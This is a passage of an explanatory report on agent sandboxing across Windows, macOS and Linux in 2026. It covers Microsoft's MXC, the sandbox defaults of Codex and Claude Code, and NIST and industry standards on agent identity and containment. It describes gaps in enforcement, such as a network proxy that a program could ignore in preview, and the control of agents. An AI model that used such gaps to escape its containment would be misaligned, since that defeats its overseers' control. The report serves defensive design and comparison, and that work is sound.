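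Commercial interest pushes in the same direction. Foley (2026) reports in *Build 2026* that Microsoft was promoting Windows as the best platform for building agents, and that MXC would connect to Agent 365 and through it to the company's security products. Cloudflare runs a network, and Silverlock puts enforcement partly in the network. Apple and Google let their own assistants call other apps' actions but don't let most rivals' agents do so. Each company's position is easy to predict from what it sells, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't make its arguments wrong.

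Claude Code and Codex use much the same tools on the same systems but still have different defaults, which inherited designs and business interests don't explain. The deeper cause is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. If makers did know, they could list an agent's permissions as they do for a phone app, and most of the other disputes would matter less. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They were drafting a NIST project and evidently had no ready answer.

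The lack of a shared measure keeps the disputes going, because makers can't easily show that their design protects people better and don't have to admit when it protects them worse. The word "agent" also makes agreement harder, since it covers systems that differ widely in their autonomy and tools, as Pirch and colleagues note.

### What this costs a developer who supports three systems

Without a shared layer, a small company that makes a coding agent for Windows, macOS and Linux has to build three sandboxes, as OpenAI did for Codex.

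Microsoft's MXC removes much of that work by accepting one policy for all three systems. But the same policy may not give the same protection on each. The Mac lacks rules for particular hosts, and during the preview Microsoft couldn't enforce the network proxy on Linux or macOS, so a program could ignore it.

The company therefore has to test everything on each system. The earlier website policy had eight expected results, so testing it on three systems takes 24 checks, which the company should repeat whenever an operating system or MXC changes. It could instead write only rules that work on all three, but then its Windows users would lose protection that Windows could have given them.

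Operating systems also differ in ways that lie outside any sandbox. A Mac may ask the user for permission before the agent opens the Documents folder, and the company that makes the agent has to explain that prompt. If a customer wants logs that separate the agent's actions from the employee's, the company can offer an agent account on Windows but has to find another method on a Mac. Large firms can pay for this work, but a small one may support a single system properly and release the agent on the others with weaker limits, as even Anthropic did with Claude Code on Windows.

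### What the standards bodies are writing

Standards could reduce these costs, but most of the drafts address topics other than isolation. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, has three parts, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

NIST's identity project is the most developed. The February paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a practical guide for organisations and considers existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one service grant another limited access. It covers office assistants, security work and software development, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. It also doesn't propose a way to isolate an agent on a device. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

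The August post comes closest to the subject. In it, NIST recommends a hardened harness for local agents and suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, but doesn't specify which files the container should hide or how to test it. NIST also acknowledges that specialists are "still coalescing" around preferred ways to deploy agents.

Two other government documents from the autumn use the term "super intelligence" for AI:

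- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but they aren't a design for a personal computer. The document also defines a "control incident", which could help people count failures, but the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed and so leaves out prompt injection.
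- Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks and mitigations and defines the terms. NIST (2026) published it as a draft on 9 November, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. A common vocabulary would help people compare tests, but it doesn't tell an operating system what to enforce.

Anthropic created MCP, the protocol behind Windows connectors, and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so no single agent maker owns it now. As Silverlock explains, MCP uses OAuth to control access to servers over the web, but doesn't set rules for each tool or for the details of a call. It also doesn't isolate anything on the device, so a server that an agent starts on a laptop has the user's full access unless something else confines it.

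Other groups are also working mainly on identity. South (2025) set out the open problems for the OpenID Foundation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The foundation also has a specification, AuthZEN, for asking outside software whether to allow a request. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, known for its work on replacing passwords, is in the early stages of designing agent credentials that are tied to the agents' users. A commenter on NIST's August post wrote that ISO, the international standards body, and others are working on standards for harnesses, which would come closer to isolation on the device. The comment is thin evidence and doesn't mention a published draft.

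Companies need standards where their products have to connect, and an agent from one company constantly signs in to services from another. But a Windows sandbox never has to connect to a Mac sandbox, so Microsoft and Apple can each design their own.

### How much consensus there already is

Microsoft, Cloudflare's Silverlock, NIST, Tencent's researchers and independent developers all agree that instructions to the model aren't enough and that something outside it has to enforce the limits. Their agreement is more convincing because they sell different things or nothing at all. They also mostly agree that credentials should be narrow and short-lived, and that having to approve every step wears people out.

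The agreement is less complete than it sounds, because a harness is "outside the model" but usually not "outside the agent". Pirch and colleagues' results show how much this distinction can matter.

The tools have converged too. Claude Code, Codex and MXC all use Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and seccomp and Landlock appear in several products. This is partly because a Mac offers few suitable alternatives. Even so, three companies with different products reached nearly the same design for confining a command, and a fourth company starting today would probably do the same.

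The most interesting sign of common ground is MXC's spread among rivals. In June, OpenAI's David Wiesen said only that working with Microsoft let the company "explore new patterns", but by October Microsoft had included Codex on its list of supporters. Nvidia's OpenShell, which uses MXC on Windows, also offers some common ground. Nvidia's *What sandboxed execution environment supports multiple AI coding agents* (2026) reports that one sandbox image could run Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw.

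Different agents can need different rules even in the same sandbox. OpenShell's default policy fully covered Claude Code but only part of what OpenCode needed, so OpenCode users had to add the rest.

There was no agreed way to isolate agents in December 2026, if agreement means that a developer could write one policy, get the same protection on every major operating system and find it on by default in the leading agents. Coding agents were much closer to that standard than agents that click through a person's apps.

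Even a single product can isolate its agent differently on different operating systems. Codex runs commands under separate accounts on Windows and under the developer's own account on a Mac, because that was what each system made practical. It is still unclear whether the separate accounts protect people better or are just what Windows required. To find out, someone would have to run the same tasks and attacks under both arrangements and count both the tasks that failed and the attacks that succeeded.
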